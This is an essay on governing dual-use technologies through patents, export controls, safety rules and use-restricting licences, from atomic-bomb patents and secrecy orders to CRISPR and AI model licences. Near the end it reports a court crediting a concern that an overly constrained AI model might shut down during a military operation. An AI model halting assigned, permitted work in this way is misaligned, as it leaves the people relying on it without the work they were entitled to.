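# Governing dual-use technologies with intellectual property law, export controls and safety regulation

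## What patents, export controls and safety rules each control

A dual-use technology has both ordinary civilian uses and uses that can do grave harm. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and a laboratory that studies a virus to make a vaccine can also make the virus more dangerous. Definitions differ over which harms count. The European Commission's definition covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military purposes. A 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences dealt with bioterrorism, and a later University of Maryland proposal also covered accidents. Harris (2016) compares these definitions in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, a volume from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A government concerned only about hostile use can concentrate on who obtains the technology, but if it is also concerned about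 accidents, it needs safety inspectors.

A few dual-use technologies carry catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or lasting damage to a society, but most, such as trucks, do not. Governments have tried to contain this risk with three kinds of law created for different purposes. Intellectual property law rewards inventors, export controls keep goods and knowledge from adversaries, and safety regulation protects workers and neighbours.

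### The three kinds of law

A patent is a time-limited right to exclude others from using an invention. The inventor files a description detailed enough for a skilled reader to reproduce the invention, an examiner checks that the invention is new, and the patent office publishes the description. The owner can then sue anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention in that country without permission. A patent does not give the owner permission to build the invention, and the examiner does not assess whether it is safe. It also offers little protection against a foreign weapons programme, whose engineers can work from the published description and disregard a lawsuit.

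An inventor who prefers not to publish can rely on trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can sue an employee who leaks the information or a rival who steals it, but not a rival who works it out independently. The public learns nothing, and officials may learn nothing either unless another law requires the company to tell them. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) counts intellectual property protection and government classification among the critical tools for governing things without physical form. He calls such tools "often necessary but not sufficient" and finds that effective regimes have mostly concentrated on physical assets.

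Export controls apply to anyone who sends a controlled item, or software or information about it, to a foreign destination or person. The sender needs a licence if the item is on a control list, the buyer is on a list of suspect organisations, or the buyer intends a forbidden use. Exporters apply in confidence, officials assess the sale, and customs officers and prosecutors pursue those who ship without permission. US controls also cover some goods made abroad with US technology, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". According to Harris, only 16 to 42 percent of the 38 states whose reports a researcher examined in 2008 had laws on deemed exports or on the financing and transport of weapons-related goods.

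Export controls apply when technology is transferred, so a person who misuses it at home, without passing it to a foreigner, breaks no export law. Neither does a foreign state that develops the technology itself. The physicist Scott Kemp, whose work the Harris volume cites, argues that this second gap is widening because states' industrial abilities have grown while the technologies needed for nuclear weapons have not changed for half a century.

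Safety regulation binds the operator of a hazardous site or activity. Before work starts, the operator must give a regulator a file explaining how the plant runs, how it could fail and what would happen if it did. The regulator publishes part of the file, withholds the rest, and grants or refuses a safety licence. Its inspectors can later order changes or stop the work. They are chiefly concerned with radiation, gas or infection escaping from the site. Safety rules do not treat an engineer leaving with knowledge of a design as an accident, though this may eventually do more damage.

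These laws conflict most sharply over information. Patent offices publish designs, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity*, technology in a published patent or application is not subject to the US Commerce Department's export rules. If researchers decide to keep their results restricted or proprietary, however, the results can come under export control, according to the regulations on govinfo (2023), the US government's publishing site. A company can therefore free some technology from control by publishing it, which is also the surest way to spread it. The rule is sensible, since a licence cannot recall what anyone can download, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever decides to publish.

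A safety regulator needs details that intellectual property law and export controls protect. To judge how a machine might fail, the regulator's engineers may have to see the materials, tolerances and operating limits that the company keeps as trade secrets. If the machine is going abroad, giving the safety file to the foreign regulator is itself an export.

### The supplier groups

A refusal to sell achieves little if another country makes the sale. Four groups of governments therefore keep common control lists:

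- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, covers nuclear materials and equipment, and also goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.
- The Australia Group covers the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, including more than 125 pathogens and toxins by Harris's count in 2016.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987, covers missiles and other means of delivering weapons of mass destruction.
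- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods, among them equipment related to software for breaking into computers.

The multilateral export control groups are political understandings without the force of a treaty, and each member issues its own licences. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, needed more than seven years to agree on tighter rules for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and China agreed to supply reactors to Pakistan in breach of the group's guidelines. By 2016, about 110 states could make items on the group's dual-use list, but it had only 46 members. A UN Security Council resolution has required every state to maintain export controls since 2004, though enforcement is patchy.

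### One centrifuge under three laws

Suppose a US company has designed a better gas centrifuge. The machine spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich it for most power reactors, which need a little more, and for a practical warhead, which needs at least 80 percent.

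The company first applies for a patent. *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports*, a section of the Atomic Energy Act published on govinfo, bars patents on inventions "useful solely" in an atomic weapon. A centrifuge also makes reactor fuel, so that bar does not apply. The company could have kept the design secret from competitors instead, but not from the government. The same section, in the text on FindLaw, requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, to send the government a complete description unless a patent application already contains one.

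The government may then impose a secrecy order. As IPWatchdog's *Export Control Issues in U.S. Patent Prosecution* (2024) explains, the patent office keeps examining the application but does not publish it, and the company is either barred from filing abroad or limited to at most 18 favoured countries. The company can have the order lifted if it shows that the invention is already public. Much of the design is also likely to be Restricted Data, the US category of nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Even if a patent is granted, it gives a weaker right than usual, because the law in govinfo's *Nonmilitary utilization* allows the nuclear authorities, after offering the owner a hearing, to declare an important nuclear patent "affected with the public interest" and open it to licensing.

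A foreign utility then asks to buy, and the company has to deal with several agencies because US law divides nuclear exports by the form they take. The patent office approves the export of unclassified technology in a patent application, and the Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear material (govinfo, 2010). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that the Commerce Department does not control technology for producing that material. The centrifuges themselves need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while the pressure gauges that monitor them, which other industries also use, come under the Commerce Department.

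James Acton's chapter in the Harris volume describes three strategies that advanced nuclear states have followed: develop a technology and refuse to transfer it, develop it and sell it under conditions such as international inspection, or refrain from developing it and urge others to do the same. In practice, states mix these strategies. For example, a supplier can sell sealed machines but keep the drawings.

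Finally, to run the centrifuges at home, the company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which examines safety, physical security and the accounting for nuclear material. The Commission does not consider whether a profitable new process would encourage other countries to copy it. When it licensed a laser enrichment plant in 2012, it interpreted its role in preventing proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more states) as limited to the applicant's handling of classified information. In 2013 it rejected a petition from the American Physical Society to require proliferation assessments for new enrichment and reprocessing plants, on the ground that such risks were for Congress or the president to consider. Yet the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, had concluded that the Commission could reasonably claim the authority to require such assessments.

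So the company can satisfy all three systems without any official having to decide whether the better centrifuge makes the world safer. European safety rules require governments to justify a new practice involving radiation by weighing its benefits against the harm to health, and Acton proposes that states weigh proliferation in the same way. He concedes that this would be hard. In the laser case, some answers depended on classified information and others on difficult political judgements, and he did not think the outcome was obvious.

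### When governments can agree on limits

National law has limited power over a technology that many countries possess. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked which technologies lend themselves to arms control agreements and proposed two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical features, how far the two development paths diverge, patterns of deployment and how quickly a civilian asset can become a military one. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It rises as the technology becomes cheaper and people find more uses for it.

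If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer inspection to catch cheating on an agreement. If the technology is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon may also learn about many others, along with commercial secrets. A technology with both problems falls into what the authors call a "dead zone", where any inspection good enough to detect cheating would reveal too much.

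To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves. Some changed character over time, so the list yields 29 cases. They graded both variables as high or low for each case, then examined the agreements that states reached or failed to reach.

| Type of technology | Prediction | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Best prospects | 2: long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology | Agreements on both |
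| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on the other three |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Agreements with limited inspection | 16, including warships and aircraft | Limits in many cases, often with no inspections |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | Dead zone | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

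Rockets are the most persuasive case because the rivals stayed the same while missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellite surveillance could instead explain the agreement, but a 1971 US intelligence estimate stressed the physical differences between the rockets.

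The rest of the evidence is looser. The authors graded the variables themselves, and they count the Biological Weapons Convention in favour of the theory because its verification was so weak, although governments did sign it. They also left out components and supporting technologies such as microprocessors and cryptography, so their results do not directly cover computer chips or encryption. An agreement also does not necessarily reduce danger. For artificial intelligence, they predict failure because military and civilian systems will look alike and be everywhere. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capability, and accept that states would then respond only after the damage is done.

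The Harris volume takes a broader view and lists three possible aims of governance: preventing hostile development and use, controlling access to materials, equipment and knowledge, and promoting safe and secure handling. It judges how governable a technology is by its history and uses, the availability of the necessary materials, the effort a weapon requires and the harm the weapon could do. By these criteria, nuclear technology is the most governable and information technology the least, with biology in between. Rosner, in the *Preface*, adds that rules need someone who can identify and punish violators, and that controls weaken over time as high-precision tools become ordinary products.

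Harris also draws three lessons about political will. Governments accept restrictions on their own technology when the stakes are high enough, which so far has meant a threat to human life. Where they do not agree on the threat, they want a reward, such as access to civilian technology. They achieve little unless they regard the problem as a shared responsibility. Her comparative table of governance measures contains no patent or trade secret rules, and she notes in it that nuclear safety rules are entirely distinct from those on proliferation and security. That separation makes it easy to credit a law with success at one task and overlook the damage it does at another. A fair test of any combination of these laws has to cover whether it reduced access to the means of mass harm, whether it reduced accidents, and how far progress on one aim set back the other.

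## State-owned atomic patents and secrecy orders on inventions

An ordinary patent gives the inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention. A government that owns the rights to an invention can exclude every private company in the country from using it. If the government also orders the patent office to keep the application secret, it keeps its priority over later applicants without disclosing how the invention works. The United States did both during the Second World War, most thoroughly for the atomic bomb.

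### The Manhattan Project's patents

In the summer of 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt directed officials to control the atomic project through patents as far as they could, and the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that built the bomb, describes how they did so. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, had championed the policy, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, supported it. According to *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, they wanted to prepare for government control of atomic energy after the war and to stop scientists and contractors from using their inventions as leverage over policy. Wellerstein told a radio reporter, in a story carried by WVIA (2008), that the aim was a "patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". Bush had already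 begun censoring patents in the field after the US patent office received an application resembling one that French physicists had filed in Britain for a reactor.

The government acquired most of its rights by contract. Some early research contracts had a "long-form" clause that let the contractor keep the patent and gave the government a licence for military use. A "short-form" clause let the government's contracting officer decide whether to file a patent application and who would own any resulting patent. After Roosevelt's directive, officials renegotiated the long-form contracts into short-form ones and backdated the change.

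They made exceptions where a company brought its own expertise. For example, a manufacturer that adapted its standard products for the project could keep exclusive rights outside atomic energy. The chemical company Du Pont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, insisted on having no patent rights there. General Electric at first demanded to keep any invention unimportant to the project. By the end of 1946 the patent staff were administering 2,424 contracts and subcontracts.

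Government employees had to assign their inventions to the state, and consultants signed an agreement to do so before learning about the work. A contractor received its final payment only after certifying that it had searched its laboratory notebooks for unreported inventions. One man's son, who took his father's patent to a PBS television programme, reported that his father said only that he had sold it to the government for a dollar.

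Staff at each site wrote up the inventions and drafted the patent applications. Captain Robert Lavender, a retired naval officer, ran the patent division from Washington, where his staff decided what was patentable and filed the applications. He asked the Commissioner of Patents to place nearly all of them under secrecy orders. The patent office stored the most sensitive ones in separate safes. The Manhattan District history describes examiners working on the applications, with a few senior people handling certain cases, although the WVIA story says the applications went into a vault unread. Lavender's staff kept away from private inventors' applications that the patent office had referred for secrecy review, so that nobody could accuse the government of copying them.

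Officials also filed some applications in England and Canada through American diplomats. They hoped to trade rights with inventors there, giving up foreign claims outside the field of atomic energy in exchange for atomic energy claims in the United States.

By December 1946 the division had recorded 5,600 inventions in 493 technical classes. Wellerstein writes that these led to about 2,100 patent applications. According to the official history, 2,100 applications were approved, and the division had filed 1,766 of them. Wellerstein estimates that the patent office has since granted at least 500 of the wartime patents. The longest delay he found was for a method of measuring how far a fluorine-containing gas had corroded nickel, probably for use in uranium enrichment. The government applied for the patent in September 1945 and received it in July 2004.

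### Inventors who had a prior claim

In 1934, before anyone had discovered fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard applied in Britain for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction and asked the government to keep it secret. British law allowed inventors to keep a weapons patent secret by assigning it to the Crown, and Szilard's remained secret until 1949. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, by the researcher Katja Grace, Wellerstein says Szilard never expected the patent to stop the Germans. He wanted British officials to take the idea seriously and pay for research, which they did not do.

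Szilard's dispute with the Manhattan Project was over a later invention, the working reactor he devised with Enrico Fermi. He tried to use his rights in the reactor to gain a say in how the project was run. Groves told him to sign over those rights or leave, and Szilard signed. The government applied for the reactor patent in December 1944 and received it in May 1955.

Groves could win that argument because he controlled access to the work, but he had less power over inventions that predated the contracts. The chemist Glenn Seaborg's team had done most of its fundamental research on plutonium before coming under a government contract. Bush, the University of California and the inventors all wanted the patents, and the dispute lasted a decade. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project, settled it by awarding each inventor $100,000. Fermi held an ordinary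 published patent from 1940 on the use of slow neutrons to make radioactive substances. *Slow Neutrons*, by the historian Simone Turchetti, describes Fermi's quarrel with the government over royalties for the patent's use during and after the war.

### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

Newman and Miller's *Patents and Atomic Energy* (1947) pointed out that wartime secrecy orders only postponed publication and that the law authorising them probably did not cover applications filed in peacetime. James Newman, who had been counsel to the Senate committee on atomic energy, described a bitter fight in Congress. The House of Representatives voted at one stage for patent provisions with no secrecy for atomic devices, although it also voted for the death penalty for disclosing atomic information. The Senate's stricter version prevailed.

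The patent section of the *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585* barred patents on any invention "useful solely" in producing fissionable material or using it in a weapon. It revoked existing patents of that kind and promised just compensation. If an invention also had other uses, as a vacuum pump does, the owner kept the patent but could not enforce it against atomic production or weapons work. Scientists could build patented apparatus for their own nuclear research without the owner's permission. The patent office had to tell the Atomic Energy Commission about relevant applications, and the Commission could buy or requisition the rights.

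Newman and Miller thought the ban deprived inventors of little practical value. The Act already prohibited anyone from making production equipment without a licence, and only the government could use an atomic weapon, so a private patent would have had no market.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* controlled information separately from patents. It defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. The Commission could release data if it decided publication would not harm national security. Anyone who disclosed the data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it. The Act also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

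By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to develop nuclear power, so it made much of the field patentable again. It dropped the ban on patents for producing fissionable material and kept only the ban on patents for weapons, which remains in the US Code's *Patents and Inventions*. To prevent the first patent owners from excluding everyone else, Congress added compulsory licensing for nuclear inventions of primary importance. The Act's section on *Nonmilitary utilization* gave the Commission 60 days to hold a hearing after a company applied for a licence.

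The 1954 Act also led officials to declassify old patent applications that might help industry. Wellerstein found that the patent office then granted most of the more than 150 patents on the calutron, a machine that separates uranium isotopes with magnets.

Some weapon parts were also patented, because the ban applied only to inventions with no other use. A patent issued in 1967 describes a pressure switch for "airborne ordnance devices", but Wellerstein recognised the cable harness in its drawings as that of the first atomic bombs. Another, issued in 1976, covers a switch that closes many circuits almost simultaneously, which Donald Hornig invented to set off the 32 explosive charges around a plutonium core. By 1976 six countries had tested nuclear explosives, so the harm was probably small. Even so, officials published parts of a bomb design partly to complete the paperwork. An Energy Department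 lawyer told Wellerstein that issuing old patents secured taxpayer-funded property and gave the inventors recognition.

### How a secrecy order works today

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the wartime power to inventions of every kind in peacetime. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's daily journal, describes the main procedures. Together with the statute, they work as follows:

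1. Patent office staff compare each application with a list of sensitive technologies supplied by the defence agencies.
2. They refer possible matches to the agencies concerned. In the 1990s the agencies sought orders on 5 to 10 percent of the applications they reviewed.
3. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue an order. One type lets the applicant file in certain friendly countries, another applies the rules for classified information, and a general order covers everything else.
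4. The examiner continues work only until the application is ready for approval, and the office grants no patent while the order is in force.
5. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times. In a declared national emergency no renewal is necessary, and because President Truman's declaration of 1950 remained in force, yearly review did not really begin until 1979.
6. The applicant can ask the patent office to lift or relax the order, but the office passes the request to the defence agency for a decision. An appeal to the Secretary of Commerce is also possible.

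An inventor whose application would have succeeded without the secrecy order can claim compensation. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of the sum it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Losses are difficult to prove, however, when the inventor is not allowed to show the invention to customers. Anyone who discloses it anyway risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent rights.

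Inventors need a foreign-filing licence to file abroad first, because otherwise they could easily evade the Act. Filing an application in the United States counts as a request for a licence. The patent office expects about 6,900 requests a year for quick licences from people who have not filed there, and 144 for retroactive licences from people who filed abroad by mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures, shows a sharp recent increase in new secrecy orders.

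| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The Navy requested 168 of the new orders in 2024 and the Air Force requested 113. The Energy Department, which is responsible for nuclear weapons work, requested one. Orders treating an invention as classified rose from 8 to 94 in a year. The table does not include a reason for the increase, and outsiders cannot easily work it out because the government has not released the criteria that reviewers use (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

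Most orders concern inventions developed with government involvement, and agencies renew most of them year after year (Federation of American Scientists, 2016, 2017). Orders on private inventors, including a few cryptographers in the 1970s, have been more contentious. The patent office nevertheless expects to receive only five petitions a year asking for an order to be lifted. Defence contractors may not mind secrecy, since their main customer can still buy the invention, but other applicants may have decided that petitioning is hopeless.

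### What secrecy cost in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) uses wartime records to measure how secrecy orders affected firms and whether they kept technology out of public view. Between 1940 and 1945 the patent office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, compared with about one in 5,000 from 2005 to 2015. At the height of the war it ordered secrecy for more than half the applications in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted most of the wartime orders on 30 November 1945 but kept the nuclear patents secret. Gross excluded the Manhattan Project's patents from his analysis.

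Gross identified 8,475 secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. His comparison group was other patents of the same technical class and filing year, including 13,131 that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. Officials had chosen the more important inventions, which later patents cited unusually often, so simply comparing secret and open patents would have hidden the damage from secrecy. Gross therefore compared longer and shorter periods of secrecy. An application filed in 1940 could remain under an order for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months.

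Firms that received secrecy orders at a high rate were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect persisted through 1960. It was concentrated among small firms and firms without government research contracts. Some of them may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thinks it more likely that they cut back or redirected their research, since he would expect large firms, rather than small ones, to switch to trade secrets.

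Secrecy also held back products. In 1944 and 1946, Du Pont's catalogues included about a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret patents. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

Long secrecy also held back later inventors. Among firms outside the wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer, relative to comparable open patents. Gross found no such effect for government research contractors, who could ask permission to share inventions with suppliers. The effect was greatest among inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. He concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on work but did not permanently suppress the original ideas.

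To look for leaks, Gross traced 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents through other patents and through books scanned by Google. Words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones until 1945, when their use jumped. This suggests that the orders had kept the technology out of print. But the jump may partly reflect the end of other wartime secrecy rules at about the same time. The legal scholar Randal Picker (2014) recounts that the government released the story of radar on 14 August 1945, more than three months before it lifted most of the secrecy orders. The test also could not detect spying, because a spy who copied an application would not have put its new words into print.

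### Did the patents control the bomb?

The day after the bombing of Hiroshima, newspapers printed a statement by Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, saying that the government had kept the weapon from its enemies by controlling patents and uranium ore. Picker finds the use of patents astonishing, since a country prepared to attack the United States would be unlikely to respect its patents. Controlling ore could stop a rival, because it could not build a bomb without uranium, whatever it knew.

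Bush did not rely on patents to hold back other countries either. In September 1945 he wrote to President Truman that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in construction details and manufacturing processes. He argued that the United States could not keep the science from the Russians without also keeping it from most American scientists, and he favoured international control. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested its own bomb in 1949.

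Lavender gave the Senate committee a more convincing explanation in 1946. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, asked why anyone needed to patent the bomb itself. Lavender replied that he had expected outside scientists to start filing applications as soon as the bomb went off, and that the first to file would have an advantage in any dispute over who had invented what. He was protecting the government from claims by its own citizens. Newman and Miller observed that any private person who built an atomic bomb could now be sued.

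The monopoly did have some effect at home. It took away Szilard's bargaining power and kept contractors from owning the core of a new industry that the public had paid for. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission inherited a large body of rights that it would otherwise have had to buy or litigate over. These effects mattered mostly before August 1946, when no atomic energy law existed. After that, Congress could revoke patents and require licences whether or not the government owned the inventions. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) likewise describes the programme as an improvised attempt to control a new and almost unregulated technology by law, one that looks inadequate in hindsight.

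The patents therefore did little to reduce the danger of nuclear war, and the programme also created a security risk. The Manhattan Project protected its work by using code names and by dividing the work so that few people knew more than their own part. But a patent application has to explain an invention in plain technical language, and Lavender had collected applications covering the whole process, including the bomb, in one office. The senators were not reassured when he told them about the separate safes.

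## Use restrictions in patent and software licences

Manhattan Project officials collected patents so that no private company could own atomic energy. A private patent owner has the same right to exclude others and can use it more selectively, by licensing most uses of an invention and refusing a few. A licence is essentially a promise not to sue a company for infringement if it keeps to the permitted uses. A company that goes beyond them breaches its contract and infringes the patent, and the owner can ask a court for damages or an order to stop. The owner can also write penalties into the licence.

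A use restriction is effective only if the owner holds a valid right over the licensed technology and the user cannot get an equally good substitute elsewhere. The owner must also be able to detect violations and be willing to sue over them.

### The Broad Institute's CRISPR licences

CRISPR is a gene-editing tool that can disable, replace or insert specific pieces of DNA. The Broad Institute, a research centre of MIT and Harvard, owned what many considered the foundational patents, although the University of California was contesting them. In September 2016 the Broad announced that it had licensed them to the seed company Monsanto for use in agriculture. Its chief business officer, Issi Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, listed the uses that its agricultural licences exclude:

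- **Gene drives.** These make an engineered gene pass to almost all of an organism's offspring, so that it spreads through a wild population. The Broad prohibits them outright.
- **Sterile seeds.** Seed companies could use these "terminator" seeds to force farmers to buy new seed every year. The ban does not cover plants that are naturally sterile.
- **Tobacco.** Licensees may modify tobacco only for research with no commercial tobacco product in view, or to manufacture something else in the plant, such as a therapeutic protein.

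Rozen wrote that the Broad had consulted outside experts, but he did not name them or the people who drafted the terms. He acknowledged that federal agencies already oversaw many of these issues. An earlier licence gave the company Editas Medicine exclusive rights to use CRISPR in human medicine. Editas agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells (eggs and sperm), and not to modify animal cells to grow organs for transplant into people.

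*The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) recommends such terms to restrain a technology while governments are still debating it. A patent owner can act alone, whereas a statute needs agreement among many parties. The owner has often developed the technology and may be the first to foresee its controversial uses. Courts will enforce a licence but not most professional guidelines. The parties can also tailor the terms to one business, and a company that has negotiated a restriction may be more willing to respect it. The paper even counts a patent's expiry as an advantage, because it gives legislators a distant deadline.

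They concede that restrictions lower the price of a licence, so an institution that depends on patent income may refuse to include them. An owner also has to judge what is good for communities it may know little about. Owners may disagree, and one may license a use that the others have refused. The authors therefore want licences to complement public rules, and they urge owners to publish their restrictions and reasons, as the Broad did. Their point about negotiation is weaker than it looks, because Monsanto took part but farmers and people living near a release did not.

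Of the agricultural terms, the gene-drive ban is the most directly relevant to catastrophic risk, because a gene drive could disrupt an ecosystem or wipe out a species. But the ban applies only to licensees, and the Broad made its tools freely available to universities and non-profit laboratories, where scientists were already building gene drives.

### Esvelt's plan for gene-drive patents

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, worked out in 2014 how to build a gene drive with CRISPR and filed for a patent. A few months later, a California laboratory independently had the same idea and used it to turn fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safety controls. Esvelt imagined an escaped fly spreading the yellow trait across the country.

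Kevin Esvelt proposed using gene drive patents to control university scientists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Stop "Gene Spills" Before They Happen* (2016). Anyone who wanted to use the patented methods would have to publicly disclose their planned experiments and follow containment procedures that he and other scientists had agreed in 2015. The patent would have worked much like a safety licence. He compared the plan to "copyleft", in which programmers use their copyright to keep software open.

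American patent owners traditionally do not sue academics over basic research, although the law allows them to. Jacob Sherkow, a law professor and one of Guerrini's co-authors, thought the plan could work but warned that Esvelt might have to sue people. Esvelt also needed help from his past and present employers. Harvard had filed the gene-drive patent application, and he was still talking to lawyers there and at MIT about using their basic CRISPR patents.

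Four years later, in slides for the European Parliament, Esvelt (2020) wrote that intellectual property was keeping gene drive entirely non-profit. He was still calling for researchers to post their proposals in a registry before starting experiments, and to proceed only with a local community's sponsorship. The patents may have kept companies out, but they had not yet made scientists as open as he wanted.

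### Licences for AI models

Copyright owners can set similar conditions on software. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, which let people use and adapt a model but forbid listed uses, such as spreading malware. Companies attach similar acceptable-use policies to "open-weight" models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, the numbers that make up the trained system.

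*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) counted 41,700 software repositories under RAIL licences in January 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Of the almost 650,000 models that had a licence, 12.1 percent had use restrictions and 61.5 percent had ordinary open-source licences, which allow any use.

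McDuff and colleagues also studied 308 licences that developers had put together from a menu of clauses. Developers often chose clauses against disinformation, but chose clauses on warfare, injury or death less often. The researchers suggest that developers found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

A copyright licence also requires that copyright protect the licensed material. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights probably lack this protection, because a court could regard them as purely functional. The developer would then have to rely on contract law, which binds only people who dealt with the developer. Some US courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. Terms against using a model's outputs to train a competitor would probably be even harder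 to enforce than terms against harmful uses.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued anyone for breaking these terms, despite clear opportunities. For example, the licences of open image generators almost universally prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, but San Francisco's City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued websites that used open models for this purpose.

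Meta's terms for Llama, its family of open-weight models, forbid use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese army's leading research body, described ChatBIT, a version of Llama 2 they had adapted to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report published by Dawn, quotes Meta calling any such use unauthorised. Meta could do little more, because the researchers already had the weights.

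ChatBIT was probably not very dangerous. The researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, and a Meta vice president doubted that so little data could achieve much, though Meta had an interest in playing the matter down. But the licence terms would have been no more effective against a far more capable model. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also judged that Llama's ban on military use remained hard to enforce.

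### Restrictions in 2025 and 2026

Some leading developers have since dropped their restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions but put its next major model, R1, under the permissive MIT licence. Google's earlier Gemma models came with a list of prohibited uses. Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that the new version would use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such list. McDuff and colleagues link such changes to uncertainty about clauses that no court has tested. They also describe tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". A code scanner may detect that a company is using a model, but establishing what the company uses it for is much harder.

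A developer that keeps the weights and runs the model for its customers is in a stronger position because it can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, clashed over such terms. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic rejected that language on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

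Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The courts have disagreed about the government's response, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation and blocked an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic filed a further petition in October. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

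The appeals court's ruling lets the department stop using Claude but does not force Anthropic to change its terms. The department evidently took those terms seriously, since it tried to have them removed and then dropped Anthropic. The ChatBIT researchers, by contrast, did not need to negotiate. Keeping control of the weights made Anthropic's restrictions much harder to ignore, but it also exposed the company to retaliation from its most powerful customer.

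### Four limits, and what licences can still do

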